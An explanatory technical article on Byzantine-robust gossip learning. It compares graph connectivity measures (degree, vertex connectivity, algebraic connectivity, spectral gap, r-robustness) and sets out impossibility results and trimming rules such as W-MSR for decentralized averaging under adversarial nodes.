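# Byzantine-Robust Gossip Learning on Sparse Networks: How Graph Connectivity Limits Robustness

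## Gossip learning, Byzantine nodes and measures of connectivity

Gossip learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. Each computer, or node, keeps its own copy of the model and its own data, and exchanges model parameters only with its neighbours, the nodes it is directly linked to. The nodes and links form a graph, which is often sparse, meaning that most pairs of nodes have no link. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) gives the example of sensors that can communicate only over short distances.

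Some nodes may malfunction, or an attacker may control them. A Byzantine node may send any message, including the most harmful one, while an honest node follows the protocol. Researchers have designed many averaging rules that tolerate a limited number of Byzantine nodes, but most of their proofs assume either a trusted server or a network in which every node is linked to every other. A node in a sparse graph has only a few messages to compare. How much honest nodes elsewhere can help it depends on how the graph is connected, and different measures of connectivity can give very different results for the same network.

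### A gradient step, then an average

Decentralized algorithms alternate between two stages, which *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) describes as a local update and a communication with neighbours. The aim is a single set of parameters x that minimises the average of the nodes' losses, where node i's loss f_i measures the model's error on node i's own data. In round t, node i first takes an ordinary step of gradient descent:

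x_i(t+½) = x_i(t) − η g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of f_i, estimated on a random batch of node i's data, and η is the learning rate. Node i then sends the result to its neighbours, receives theirs, and computes a weighted average:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t+½)

The sum runs over node i and its neighbours. Repeating the second formula without any gradient steps is called gossip averaging. If all the nodes are honest and the graph is connected, every node's value converges to the average of the starting values, even though nodes communicate only with their neighbours. In training, the same process spreads the effect of each node's data across the network, one link per round.

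The numbers W_ij are the mixing weights. He and colleagues require them to be non-negative, to be positive exactly where a link exists, and to sum to 1 at each honest node. They also require the weights between honest nodes to be symmetric (W_ij = W_ji), which preserves the average. In one round, node j moves node i by W_ij(x_j − x_i) and node i moves node j by the opposite amount, so the sum of their values stays the same.

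A simple way to get such weights is the Metropolis rule. Write d_i for the degree of node i, which is its number of neighbours. For each link between i and j the rule sets

W_ij = 1 / (max(d_i, d_j) + 1)

and each node gives whatever remains to itself. A node with two neighbours, one of degree 2 and one of degree 4, gives them weights of 1/3 and 1/5 and keeps 7/15. Xiao, Boyd and Lall, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, point out that a node needs to know only its neighbours' degrees. Two rounds of messages suffice, one for counting neighbours and one for exchanging the counts, and no node has to know the layout of the graph or even how many nodes it contains.

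The more obvious choice, in which each node gives equal weight to its own value and each neighbour's, does not preserve the average. For example, if a hub holds 0 and three outer nodes, linked only to the hub, each hold 4, the true average is 3. Equal weighting leads all four nodes to agree on 2.4, because the hub has more links and so more influence. With Metropolis weights they agree on 3.

### What one Byzantine neighbour can do

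*On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* describes gossip as naturally resilient to nodes that drop out temporarily, since information can still travel along other paths. Byzantine nodes are much harder to handle. In the standard threat model, they know the algorithm and every honest node's data and current model, and they can coordinate. He and colleagues assume that a Byzantine node cannot directly alter an honest node's state or tamper with messages between honest nodes, so it can do harm only through the messages it sends over its own links.

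A single Byzantine neighbour can defeat a plain average. Suppose an honest node holds the value 4, its honest neighbour sends 6, and a Byzantine neighbour sends v. With equal weights, the node's new value is (4 + 6 + v)/3. The attacker can make this 1,000 by sending v = 2,990, or −1,000 by sending v = −3,010. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that if a rule is a fixed linear combination of the inputs with non-zero weights, one Byzantine participant can make the output equal to any vector it chooses. It subtracts the other participants' contributions from its target and divides by its own weight. Giving it a small weight offers no protection, since it can send a larger number. The damage also spreads, because the affected node passes its corrupted value on in the next round.

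Robust aggregation rules limit this effect. The median of 4, 6 and 2,990 is 6. A trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values at both ends before averaging, also gives 6. Clipping limits how far a neighbour's model can differ from the node's own; with a limit of 3, the node treats 2,990 as 7 and arrives at about 5.7. A model has many parameters, so researchers apply the median and the trimmed mean to each coordinate separately, or use rules that work on whole vectors, such as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects the vector closest to a set number of its nearest other vectors. These rules bound the error but do not recover the honest average of 5, and an attacker who knows the rule can still shift the result somewhat by sending plausible values.

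The benchmark for all such rules is the fully connected case. With a trusted server that receives every gradient, Krum has a guarantee if 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n workers are Byzantine, so it tolerates just under half. Without a server, fewer than one third of the nodes may be Byzantine even if every node is linked to every other, a bound that dates to Lamport and colleagues in 1982. A network of 100 nodes can therefore have at most 33 Byzantine nodes.

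### What changes on a sparse graph

In a fully connected network, the nodes can run a secure broadcast protocol, which guarantees that all honest nodes end up with identical copies of each message. A Byzantine node can still send a bad model, but it has to send the same one to everyone. He and colleagues explain why this protocol is unavailable on general graphs. Nodes can instead sign their messages cryptographically, but the communication required grows with the square of the number of nodes, and every node must know a unique identifier for every other.

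A Byzantine node on a sparse graph can send a different false model to each neighbour, and those neighbours have no reliable way to compare what they received. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) allows this in its threat model. Some older work studies a weaker adversary, often called "malicious", which must send the same value to all its neighbours. Guarantees against that adversary do not automatically hold against a Byzantine one.

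In a sparse network, an honest node also receives far fewer honest messages. In a complete graph of 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, each honest node receives 89 honest models. In a grid where every node has four neighbours, four of the ten Byzantine nodes can surround an honest node and leave it with no honest messages. If the Byzantine nodes cut the honest ones into separate groups, the honest nodes cannot train on their combined data. He and colleagues therefore assume that the honest subgraph, the network left after removing the Byzantine nodes and their links, is connected.

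These differences change what one should count. On a complete graph the natural measure of an attack is the share of nodes that are Byzantine. He and colleagues argue that on a general graph this share is irrelevant, and that the weight the honest nodes place on Byzantine neighbours is what matters. For an honest node i they define

δ_i = the sum of W_ij over its Byzantine neighbours j

and they write δ_max for the largest δ_i in the network. One Byzantine node with links to everyone can do great damage, while a large number of them may have very little effect if the honest nodes give them little weight. Suppose one node in 100 is Byzantine. In a complete graph with Metropolis weights it supplies 1% of each honest node's average. In a ring, where each node has two neighbours, it supplies a third of the average of each node beside it. The global share is 1% both times.

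Gaucher and colleagues measure the same quantity in different units. They give each link a weight w_ij, where the weights need not sum to 1, and let b be the largest total weight that any honest node has on links to Byzantine neighbours. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node. The term Byzantine weight refers to both b and δ_max, its counterpart for weights that sum to 1.

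Under the Metropolis rule, a Byzantine node can try to raise its own weight by reporting a smaller degree than it has. The gain is limited because the formula uses the larger of the two degrees, so the weight can never exceed 1/(d_i + 1), where d_i is the victim's own degree, which the victim counts for itself. He and colleagues also offer a construction that removes this opportunity. If every node knows the largest degree possible in the network, for instance because a radio device can hold only a limited number of connections, every link can have the weight 1/(d_max + 1).

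The robust rules usually need an upper limit on the Byzantine weight as an input, which is hard to set because nobody knows in advance where the Byzantine nodes are. If they are placed at random, an engineer can pick a limit that holds in most neighbourhoods. If attackers choose their positions, the only safe limit is the total number of Byzantine nodes, as *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes. That limit makes performance much worse because each honest node has to clip many more neighbours.

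### Degree, vertex connectivity and algebraic connectivity

The simplest measure of a graph's connectivity is its minimum degree, the smallest number of neighbours any node has. Vertex connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects the graph, and by convention it is n − 1 for a complete graph of n nodes. By Menger's theorem, it also equals the largest number r such that every pair of nodes has at least r paths between them with no intermediate node in common. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) uses this theorem as its starting point.

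Vertex connectivity is about whether information can get through. To describe how fast it spreads under averaging, one needs the graph's Laplacian matrix L. Its diagonal holds the degrees of the nodes. Off the diagonal, the entry for nodes i and j is −1 if they have a link and 0 if they do not. Suppose each node holds a number x_i. Multiplying L by the list of these numbers gives, for each node, the sum of its differences from its neighbours, Σ_j (x_i − x_j). A gossip round is therefore the same as

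x(t+1) = x(t) − η L x(t)

where η is now a communication step size, separate from the learning rate. This is the form that Gaucher and colleagues use.

The eigenvalues of L govern how quickly disagreement dies out. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that L only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If all nodes hold the same number, every difference is zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. Fiedler (1973), in *Algebraic connectivity of graphs*, named the second-smallest eigenvalue the algebraic connectivity, written here as μ2. It is the smallest possible sum of the squared differences (x_i − x_j)² over all links when the values sum to zero and their squares sum to 1. μ2 is small when the nodes can disagree a lot overall while almost every pair of neighbours agrees, which happens when a graph has a bottleneck.

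For example, the Laplacian of three nodes in a line has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). If the nodes have the values 1, 0 and −1, the first differs from its neighbour by 1, the middle node's two differences cancel, and the last differs from its neighbour by −1. Multiplying by the Laplacian therefore leaves these values unchanged, so 1 is an eigenvalue. The other eigenvalues are 0 and 3, so μ2 = 1.

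Fiedler proved several facts about μ2 that matter for attacks. It is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, adding a link never lowers it, and removing k nodes lowers it by at most k. Unless the graph is complete, μ2 is also at most the vertex connectivity. A graph with a large μ2 is therefore hard to disconnect by removing nodes, but the converse does not always hold.

### Spectral gap, and two meanings of γ

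The spectral gap, γ, measures the speed of gossip directly. He and colleagues define it on the honest subgraph, as if each honest node added the weight of its Byzantine neighbours to the weight it gives itself. In the worst case, one round of plain averaging then multiplies the distance between the nodes' values and their mean by 1 − γ. If γ = 1, a single round brings complete agreement. If γ = 0, the honest subgraph is disconnected and some disagreements never shrink.

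Gaucher and colleagues also use γ and the term "spectral gap", but for a different quantity, the ratio μ2/μmax, where μmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. Calling this the eigenvalue ratio avoids confusion. An example in an earlier paper, *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), shows how the two quantities are related. If the averaging weights come from the Laplacian with a small enough step size η (η ≤ 1/μmax is safe), the spectral gap in the sense of He and colleagues is ημ2. The two quantities are equal when η = 1/μmax, but differ with other weights. On a ring of 100 nodes with Metropolis weights, for example, η is 1/3 and μmax is 4, so the spectral gap is a third larger than the eigenvalue ratio. That difference is harmless in a rough estimate, but it matters when comparing the exact thresholds in two theorems.

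### Four networks of 100 nodes

The example networks below show how the measures differ. Each has 100 nodes, all honest for now, and every link has weight 1 in the Laplacian.

In the complete graph on 100 nodes, every node is linked to the other 99. If the nodes' values sum to zero, the values of node i's neighbours sum to −x_i, so the Laplacian's value at node i is 99x_i + x_i = 100x_i. Every pattern of disagreement therefore has eigenvalue 100, and μ2 = 100.

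In the ring, the pattern that averaging removes most slowly is a single smooth wave around the circle, x_i = cos(2πi/100). Its eigenvalue is 2 − 2cos(2π/100), or about 0.004, by a calculation in Rajaraman's (2012) lecture notes on graph spectra. Neighbours hold nearly the same value, so each round of averaging changes the values very little.

The torus is a 10 by 10 grid whose edges wrap around, so every node has four neighbours. It is the product of two rings of ten nodes, one for the rows and one for the columns. Fiedler showed that the algebraic connectivity of a product graph is the smaller of its two factors' values. Both rings have the value 2 − 2cos(2π/10), so the torus's algebraic connectivity, μ2, is about 0.38.

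The last network consists of two cliques of 50 nodes each, where a clique is a group in which every node is linked to every other. A perfect matching connects them, so each node also has exactly one partner in the other clique and 50 neighbours in total. Zhang and colleagues use this construction as a warning, since its minimum degree and vertex connectivity are both half the number of nodes. Its μ2 is nevertheless only 2. If every node in one clique has the value 1 and every node in the other has the value −1, each node agrees with its 49 clique-mates and differs from its partner by 2, which gives an eigenvalue of 2. By Fiedler's product rule, this is the smallest eigenvalue apart from 0, because the graph is the product of a 50-node clique (μ2 = 50) and a single link (μ2 = 2). Larger cliques would not change μ2, even with 5,000 nodes on each side and 5,000 neighbours per node.

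The table adds the other measures, with the spectral gap calculated for Metropolis weights. The last column is the weight a node gives to any one neighbour, which is also the Byzantine weight δ_i if that neighbour is Byzantine.

| Network of 100 nodes | Degree | Vertex connectivity | μ2 | Eigenvalue ratio | Spectral gap | Weight of one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 99 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
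| Two matched cliques | 50 | 50 | 2 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.02 |
| 10 by 10 torus | 4 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.048 | 0.076 | 0.20 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.33 |

The spectral gap determines how quickly plain gossip reduces the slowest-decaying pattern of disagreement. One round removes this pattern entirely on the complete graph, but halving it takes about 9 rounds on the torus, 17 or 18 on the matched cliques and more than 500 on the ring.

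The matched cliques look more than ten times as well connected as the torus by degree and vertex connectivity, but only about five times by μ2, and the torus is ahead by spectral gap γ. This is because μ2 measures connections in absolute units, while γ measures them relative to everything else a node averages. Each node in a clique has one link to the other side, and the Metropolis rule gives that link 1/51 of the node's total weight. So a theorem that compares the number of Byzantine neighbours with μ2 may rank the two networks differently from one that compares their share of the weight with γ. Neither μ2 nor γ means much without the Byzantine weight in matching units.

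All these figures describe networks before any node turns Byzantine, whereas the theorems use the honest subgraph. Deleting k nodes from the complete graph only lowers μ2 to 100 − k. Deleting one node from the ring leaves a line of 99 nodes and cuts μ2 to about 0.001, a quarter of its previous value. Deleting two non-adjacent nodes disconnects the honest subgraph, so μ2 is zero. Gaucher and colleagues stress that for this reason the same communication network can satisfy a theorem's conditions when the Byzantine nodes are well spread and violate them when an adversary chooses their positions.

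## What no algorithm can guarantee on a sparse graph

On some networks, every averaging rule fails. Researchers have proved this in several ways since the 1980s, each time by constructing two situations in which an honest node receives the same messages but needs to give different answers. An algorithm can act only on what the node receives, so it gives the same answer in both situations and is wrong in at least one.

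### Exact agreement

In the oldest version of the problem, all honest nodes must end with the same value, and if they all start with the same value they must keep it. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that this is possible with f Byzantine nodes if and only if the network has more than 3f nodes and a vertex connectivity above 2f. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, had already shown that the limits are the same whether the nodes know every route in the network or nothing about its layout.

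Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, gave short proofs of these limits. For example, suppose three nodes, A, B and C, are all linked to one another, and one of them may be Byzantine. Suppose also that they run programs that always reach agreement. We can connect two copies of each node in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. Each node still has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, so it cannot detect that it is not in the original triangle. A, B and C start with the value 0, and A′, B′ and C′ start with 1.

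The neighbours B and C both start with 0. In the triangle, a Byzantine A could send them everything they receive from the rest of the ring by simulating the other four machines, so they must output 0. Similarly, A′ and B′ could be two honest nodes with a Byzantine C, so they must output 1. But C and A′ are also neighbours and could be two honest nodes with a Byzantine B, so they must agree. This contradicts their outputs of 0 and 1, so no such programs can exist. Replacing each machine with a group of up to f nodes extends the result to every network of 3f nodes or fewer.

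*Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) gives a simpler explanation of the connectivity limit. If a node can learn a distant node's value only through either of two intermediaries, and one of them alters the value, the node receives two conflicting reports and cannot tell which is true. A third path that avoids both intermediaries breaks the tie. In general, f Byzantine nodes can corrupt f separate paths, so the honest paths form a majority only if there are at least 2f + 1 separate paths in total. By Menger's theorem, every pair of non-adjacent nodes has that many separate paths exactly when the graph's vertex connectivity is at least 2f + 1.

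If the connectivity is only 2f, some set of 2f nodes separates the network into two sides. Suppose half of these nodes are Byzantine and report false values from the far side. The near side receives one set of values from f nodes and a conflicting set from the other f, and it would receive exactly the same messages if the two halves swapped roles. Zhang and colleagues note that f coordinated nodes can block consensus on certain functions of the starting values, whatever mechanism the honest nodes use. The average is one such function because it depends on values from both sides. On a ring, which has a vertex connectivity of 2, one Byzantine node is enough to block consensus on the average.

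In these results, f is the total number of Byzantine nodes in the network. Pirani and colleagues call this an f-total model, as opposed to an f-local model, which limits only how many Byzantine neighbours each honest node has. The Byzantine weight b is a limit of the f-local kind.

### One bridge and one Byzantine node

He and colleagues proved that on a general graph, a very small attack can cause an error that is not very small, even though gossip learning can work with approximate averages.

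Take two cliques, A and B, of 50 honest nodes each, and join them by a single link, the bridge. Add one Byzantine node with one link into each clique. The honest nodes each hold either 0 or 1 and want to estimate their average. All the nodes in A hold 0. Now compare two worlds:

- In World 1 the nodes in B also hold 0. The Byzantine node behaves as if it were the entrance to another clique just like B, in which every node holds 1. The true average is 0.
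- In World 2 the nodes in B hold 1, and the Byzantine node simulates a clique whose nodes hold 0. The true average is 0.5.

The two worlds look the same to the nodes in A. One outgoing link leads to a clique of zeros and the other to a clique of ones, and the nodes cannot tell from the messages which clique is real. They therefore arrive at the same estimate in both worlds. The correct answers are 0.5 apart, so any estimate is off by at least 0.25 in at least one world.

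This error does not shrink as the network grows. With cliques of 50, the attacker holds two of the network's 2,453 links, about 0.08%. With cliques of 500, the attacker's share falls to about 0.0008%, but the nodes in A are still off by at least 0.25 in one of the worlds. The honest subgraph is connected in both cases, which satisfies the basic assumption He and colleagues make about the network but does not prevent the error.

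Exact agreement was already impossible here under Dolev's conditions, because removing the Byzantine node and one end of the bridge disconnects the network. The new finding is that the nodes cannot reach even a rough average. He and colleagues also argue that counting separate paths is unsuited to gossip, because it cannot easily account for link weights or give guarantees after a finite number of rounds. They prefer to compare the Byzantine weight with the spectral gap. With Metropolis weights and cliques of 50, the Byzantine node contributes only about 2% of each neighbor's average. But the bridge is so narrow that the spectral gap is below 0.0008, so plain gossip moves information between the cliques far more slowly than the attacker can inject it.

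The example is extreme because all information between the two cliques passes through a single link. It shows that a bottleneck can let a tiny attack determine the outcome, but not how wide the bottleneck must be for some algorithm to tolerate such an attack.

### Three cliques and the limit 2b < μ2

Gaucher and colleagues found a precise answer for algorithms that reduce the average error. Let x̄ be the average of the honest nodes' starting models, and x_i⁺ the model that honest node i holds after running the algorithm. The algorithm is error-reducing on a graph if there is some r < 1 such that, from any starting models,

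average of ‖x_i⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ r × average of ‖x_i − x̄‖²

where both averages run over the honest nodes. This asks for very little. The nodes need not agree, and any fixed improvement will do, even 1%. They also need to achieve it only once, since repeating the algorithm may let the honest average drift. An impossibility proof for such a modest goal is correspondingly strong.

Any guarantee stated in terms of the Byzantine weight b and the algebraic connectivity μ2 of the honest subgraph must require 2b < μ2. If its assumptions allow 2b ≥ μ2, then for every algorithm there is a graph that satisfies them and on which the algorithm is not error-reducing.

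The proof uses graphs made of three cliques of m nodes each. Each node is also linked to k nodes in each of the other two cliques, assigned in circular order. With m = 4 and k = 2, for instance, node 1 of the first clique is linked to nodes 1 and 2 of the second, and node 4 to nodes 4 and 1. Each of the 12 nodes then has seven neighbours, three in its own clique and two in each of the others. One entire clique is Byzantine, but the honest nodes do not know which. Every honest node has two Byzantine neighbours, so b = 2.

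Suppose that the nodes in clique 1 hold 0 and receive 0 from clique 2 and 1 from clique 3. If clique 3 is Byzantine, all the honest nodes hold 0 and their average error is zero. An error-reducing algorithm has to leave it at zero, so the nodes in clique 1 must output 0. If instead clique 2 is Byzantine and clique 3 is honest, clique 1 receives the same messages, so its nodes output 0 again, even though the honest average is now 0.5.

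In the attack, cliques 1 and 2 are honest, with values 0 and 1, and the Byzantine clique 3 sends 0 to clique 1 and 1 to clique 2. A node in clique 1 receives three 0s from its own clique, two 0s from clique 3 and two 1s from clique 2. Clique 2 might be the Byzantine one, so the node has to stay at 0. By the same reasoning, a node in clique 2 has to stay at 1. Every honest node therefore stays at its initial squared distance of 0.25 from the true average, so no r below 1 is possible. More rounds of communication do not help, because the Byzantine clique can simulate an honest clique that started with whatever value it reports. This is the earlier ring of six machines, with a clique in place of each machine.

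The definition forbids any movement when the honest nodes already agree, but loosening it to allow a small fixed error would not avoid the problem. The nodes in clique 1 would still have to choose one output for two situations in which the correct averages are 0 and 0.5, so in one of them they would be off by at least 0.25, as on the two-clique graph of He and colleagues.

The honest subgraph consists of the two honest cliques and the links between them. As with the matched cliques, one pattern of disagreement has the value 1 throughout one clique and −1 throughout the other. Each node now differs from k neighbours in the other clique instead of one, so the eigenvalue is 2k. In every other pattern, the values within each clique sum to zero, and Gaucher and colleagues show that the eigenvalue is at least m + k − (m − k), which is also 2k. So μ2 = 2k for the honest subgraph, and since b = k,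 μ2 = 2b.

For m = 4 and k = 2, the eight eigenvalues are 0, 4, 4.59 (twice), 6 (twice) and 7.41 (twice). They add up to 40 because the sum of a Laplacian's eigenvalues equals the sum of the degrees, and each of the eight honest nodes has five honest neighbours. The second smallest eigenvalue, μ2, is 4, exactly twice the Byzantine weight b of 2. Multiplying the weight of every link by the same factor scales b and μ2 equally, so the comparison doesn't change.

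Larger cliques do not prevent the attack either. With m = 1,000 and k = 2, each honest node has 1,001 honest neighbours and only two Byzantine ones, but b is still 2, μ2 is still 4 and the attack still works. Almost all of these honest neighbours are in the node's own clique. The outcome depends on whether the honest links between the cliques outnumber the Byzantine ones, and here the two numbers are equal.

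The proof also gives the familiar limit of one third on the share of Byzantine nodes. In a complete graph with unit weights, b is the number of Byzantine nodes and μ2 of the honest subgraph is the number of honest nodes, so the condition 2b < μ2 requires more than twice as many honest nodes as Byzantine ones. With 100 nodes, 33 Byzantine nodes satisfy it (66 < 67) and 34 do not (68 > 66).

### Networks beyond the limit that may still be safe

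Gaucher and colleagues prove that any algorithm fails on at least one graph with 2b ≥ μ2, though not necessarily on all of them, so no one can prove a general guarantee from b and μ2 alone under a looser condition. A guarantee that uses some other property of the graph might still cover particular networks where 2b ≥ μ2. Gaucher and colleagues compare this with ordinary decentralized optimization, where the speed of the best algorithms depends on the eigenvalue ratio while the lower bounds on the number of rounds depend on the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes.

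For example, two matched cliques of 50 honest nodes, each also matched to a third clique of 50 Byzantine nodes, form the construction above with m = 50 and k = 1. Here b = 1 and μ2 = 2, and no algorithm is error-reducing. If the third clique is removed and one of the remaining 100 nodes is Byzantine, its partner in the other clique and its 49 clique-mates each have one Byzantine neighbour, so b is again 1. The algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph is 1.98, slightly lower than before. But this network has a vertex connectivity of 50, and Dolev's conditions allow exact agreement with up to 24 Byzantine nodes.

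Exact agreement makes it easy to reduce the error. The nodes can run an agreement protocol once for each node's starting value. All the honest nodes then have the same list of 100 values, and the 99 honest entries are correct. A trimmed mean of that list is much closer to the honest average than the starting values typically are. So two networks with almost identical values of b and μ2 can differ completely in what an algorithm can achieve.

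The table applies both tests to the four 100-node networks described earlier, with unit weights. The second column gives the largest number of Byzantine nodes that still allows exact agreement, wherever those nodes are. The third gives μ2 of the honest subgraph after one node turns Byzantine. Because b = 1, μ2 must exceed 2.

| Network of 100 nodes | Byzantine nodes allowed for exact agreement | μ2 with one Byzantine node | Is 2b < μ2? |
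|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 33 | 99 | Yes |
| Two matched cliques | 24 | 1.98 | No |
| 10 by 10 torus | 1 | below 0.4 | No |
| Ring | 0 | 0.001 | No |

The torus resembles the matched cliques on a smaller scale. One Byzantine node is enough to violate the spectral condition, but exact agreement is still possible. On the ring, one Byzantine node is too many for both the spectral condition and exact agreement.

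The classical conditions are still not a better guide to gossip learning. Unlike gossip rules, the protocols behind them relay values across the whole network, and Zhang and colleagues point out that they typically assume every node knows the complete layout, which is unrealistic in a large network. The classical conditions can also be needlessly pessimistic, because they have to hold for every placement of the Byzantine nodes. If all 50 nodes in one of the matched cliques are Byzantine, no protocol can guarantee exact agreement, because half the network is Byzantine. Yet each honest node has only one Byzantine neighbour and 49 honest ones, the honest subgraph is complete with μ2 = 50, and the condition 2b < μ2 holds easily.

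With unit weights, the μ2 of the honest subgraph is at most its vertex connectivity unless the subgraph is complete. Passing the spectral test, 2b < μ2, therefore implies that the vertex connectivity of an incomplete honest subgraph is above 2b. When b = 1, every honest node needs at least three honest neighbours for the network to pass, or two if the honest subgraph is complete. Passing the test is not quite enough for the rules now in practical use, although the best of them come within a factor of two of the limit.

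### Agreement inside the convex hull

A third goal, which falls historically between exact agreement and error reduction, is much harder to reach than either. It requires the honest nodes to agree, exactly or approximately, on a point in the convex hull of their starting vectors. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For single numbers it is the range from the smallest to the largest, and for three points in a plane it is the triangle between them. This goal is appealing because it prevents Byzantine nodes from moving the result outside the set of weighted averages of the honest vectors.

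Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, found how many nodes are needed to agree on a vector when every node is linked to every other. With d coordinates and f Byzantine nodes, a synchronous network, in which all nodes proceed in step, needs at least max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1) nodes. In an asynchronous network, where messages may take any amount of time, exact agreement is impossible, and approximate agreement needs at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes. They also gave algorithms that work with exactly these numbers of nodes.

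The number of nodes required grows with the dimension d. Suppose three nodes hold the corners of a triangle, and any one of them may be Byzantine. If one is Byzantine, the honest hull is the side between the other two corners. A safe answer would have to lie on all three sides, and no point does. Likewise, if four nodes hold the corners of a tetrahedron, its four faces have no point in common. Each extra dimension allows one more corner and so requires one more node.

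This is prohibitive for machine learning. To protect a model of a million parameters against one Byzantine node, a synchronous network would need 1,000,002 nodes. In a network of 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, the guarantee holds only for models with at most two parameters.

On sparse graphs the exact requirement is less clear. *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) extends earlier work on single numbers, for which the exact class of suitable graphs was already known. For vectors of dimension d > 1, it gives a necessary condition on the graph and a sufficient condition for an iterative algorithm, but the two do not match. A graph that meets only the necessary condition may or may not be suitable.

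Reducing the squared error avoids the problem because it doesn't require the result to lie in the hull. Suppose three honest nodes hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each replaces its vector with the coordinate-wise median, (0, 0, 0). The coordinates of every point in the hull sum to 1, so the new vector is outside it. But the average of the starting vectors is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and each node's squared distance from it has fallen from 2/3 to 1/3. Gaucher and colleagues argue that this kind of improvement is enough for decentralized gradient descent to converge, up to an error that depends on how much the nodes' data differ.

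| Goal for the honest nodes | Fully connected, synchronous network | Smallest network for one Byzantine node and a million parameters | Sparse graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree exactly | More than 3f nodes | 4 | Vertex connectivity above 2f |
| Agree inside the convex hull | At least max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1) nodes | 1,000,002 | Known conditions match only when d = 1 |
| Reduce the mean squared error | More than 3f nodes | 4 | 2b < μ2, for guarantees based only on b and μ2 |

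Exact agreement also does not depend on d, since the nodes can treat a whole model as one long message. However, it ensures only that the honest nodes end with the same model. If they start with different models, the one they agree on may not be close to the average of those models.

The hull requirement does have a practical advantage when d = 1, because a node can meet it by discarding enough extreme values. This works on the r-robust graphs, and Gaucher and colleagues leave open how r-robustness relates to algebraic connectivity.

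## Proofs for trimming rules: r-robust graphs

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied rules that discard extreme values, mostly on complete networks. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, worked out what a sparse graph needs for such a rule to work. Neither high degree nor high vertex connectivity is enough.

### The W-MSR algorithm

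The rule is called W-MSR, for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. It has one parameter, F, the largest number of bad neighbours that any honest node may have. In every round, each honest node does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values strictly larger than its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest of the values strictly below its own.
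3. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those that remain. The weights sum to 1, and each is at least some fixed positive number α.

For example, suppose F = 1 and a node holding 4 receives 3, 5, 6 and 2,990. It discards 2,990 and 3 and averages 4, 5 and 6, which gives 5. A node always keeps its own value, which the older rules could discard. The node needs no information about the network beyond its neighbours.

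LeBlanc and colleagues require that all honest values converge to the same number and that none ever leaves the range of the honest starting values. W-MSR meets the range requirement on every graph. If a Byzantine value above the honest range survived the trimming, the node would have discarded F other values at least as large. Those would also be Byzantine, so the node would have F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, more than the assumption allows. The same argument applies to values below the range.

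### A stalemate with no attacker

Agreement does depend on the graph. In the matched cliques, each of the 100 nodes has only one partner in the other clique, although the degree and vertex connectivity are both 50. Suppose every node in one clique holds 0, every node in the other holds 1, and the network runs W-MSR with F = 1.

A node holding 0 receives forty-nine 0s and a single 1. The 1 is the only larger value, so the node discards it and stays at 0. Its partner likewise discards the only 0 it receives. No node ever changes its value, although every node is honest. Plain gossip would have brought them to agreement, so the defence prevents it.

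With a larger F, trimming can fail even on better-connected graphs. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two four-node cliques, where each node has two neighbours in the other clique. The vertex connectivity is 5 out of a possible 7, but with F = 2 every node again discards everything it receives from the other clique. Eight links join the cliques, but each node has only two of them. W-MSR nodes do not relay or compare messages, so information enters a group only if one member receives enough of it directly.

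### r-reachable groups and r-robust graphs

LeBlanc and colleagues turn this observation into two definitions. A group of nodes is r-reachable if at least one node in it has r or more neighbours outside the group. A graph is r-robust if, for every pair of disjoint non-empty groups, at least one group is r-reachable. The two groups need not cover the whole graph.

An r-robust graph has vertex connectivity and minimum degree of at least r. The converse holds only for r = 1, where 1-robust means connected. A graph of n nodes is at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust, and the complete graph reaches this maximum.

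Of the four 100-node networks, the complete graph is therefore 50-robust, and the other three are only 1-robust. Each of these three contains two groups whose members have at most one neighbour outside their own group. The groups are cliques in the matched cliques, bands of five rows on the torus, and arcs of 50 nodes on the ring. W-MSR with F = 1 can therefore stall on all three networks, even without an attacker. The protocols behind Dolev's conditions avoid this on the torus and the matched cliques by relaying messages across the network.

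### The guarantees and their fault models

When every honest node has at most F Byzantine neighbours, W-MSR brings the honest nodes to agreement from any starting values if and only if the honest subgraph is (F+1)-robust. LeBlanc and colleagues extend the condition to this limit on neighbours, crediting it to Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, who found it in 2012 for at most F Byzantine nodes in the whole network.

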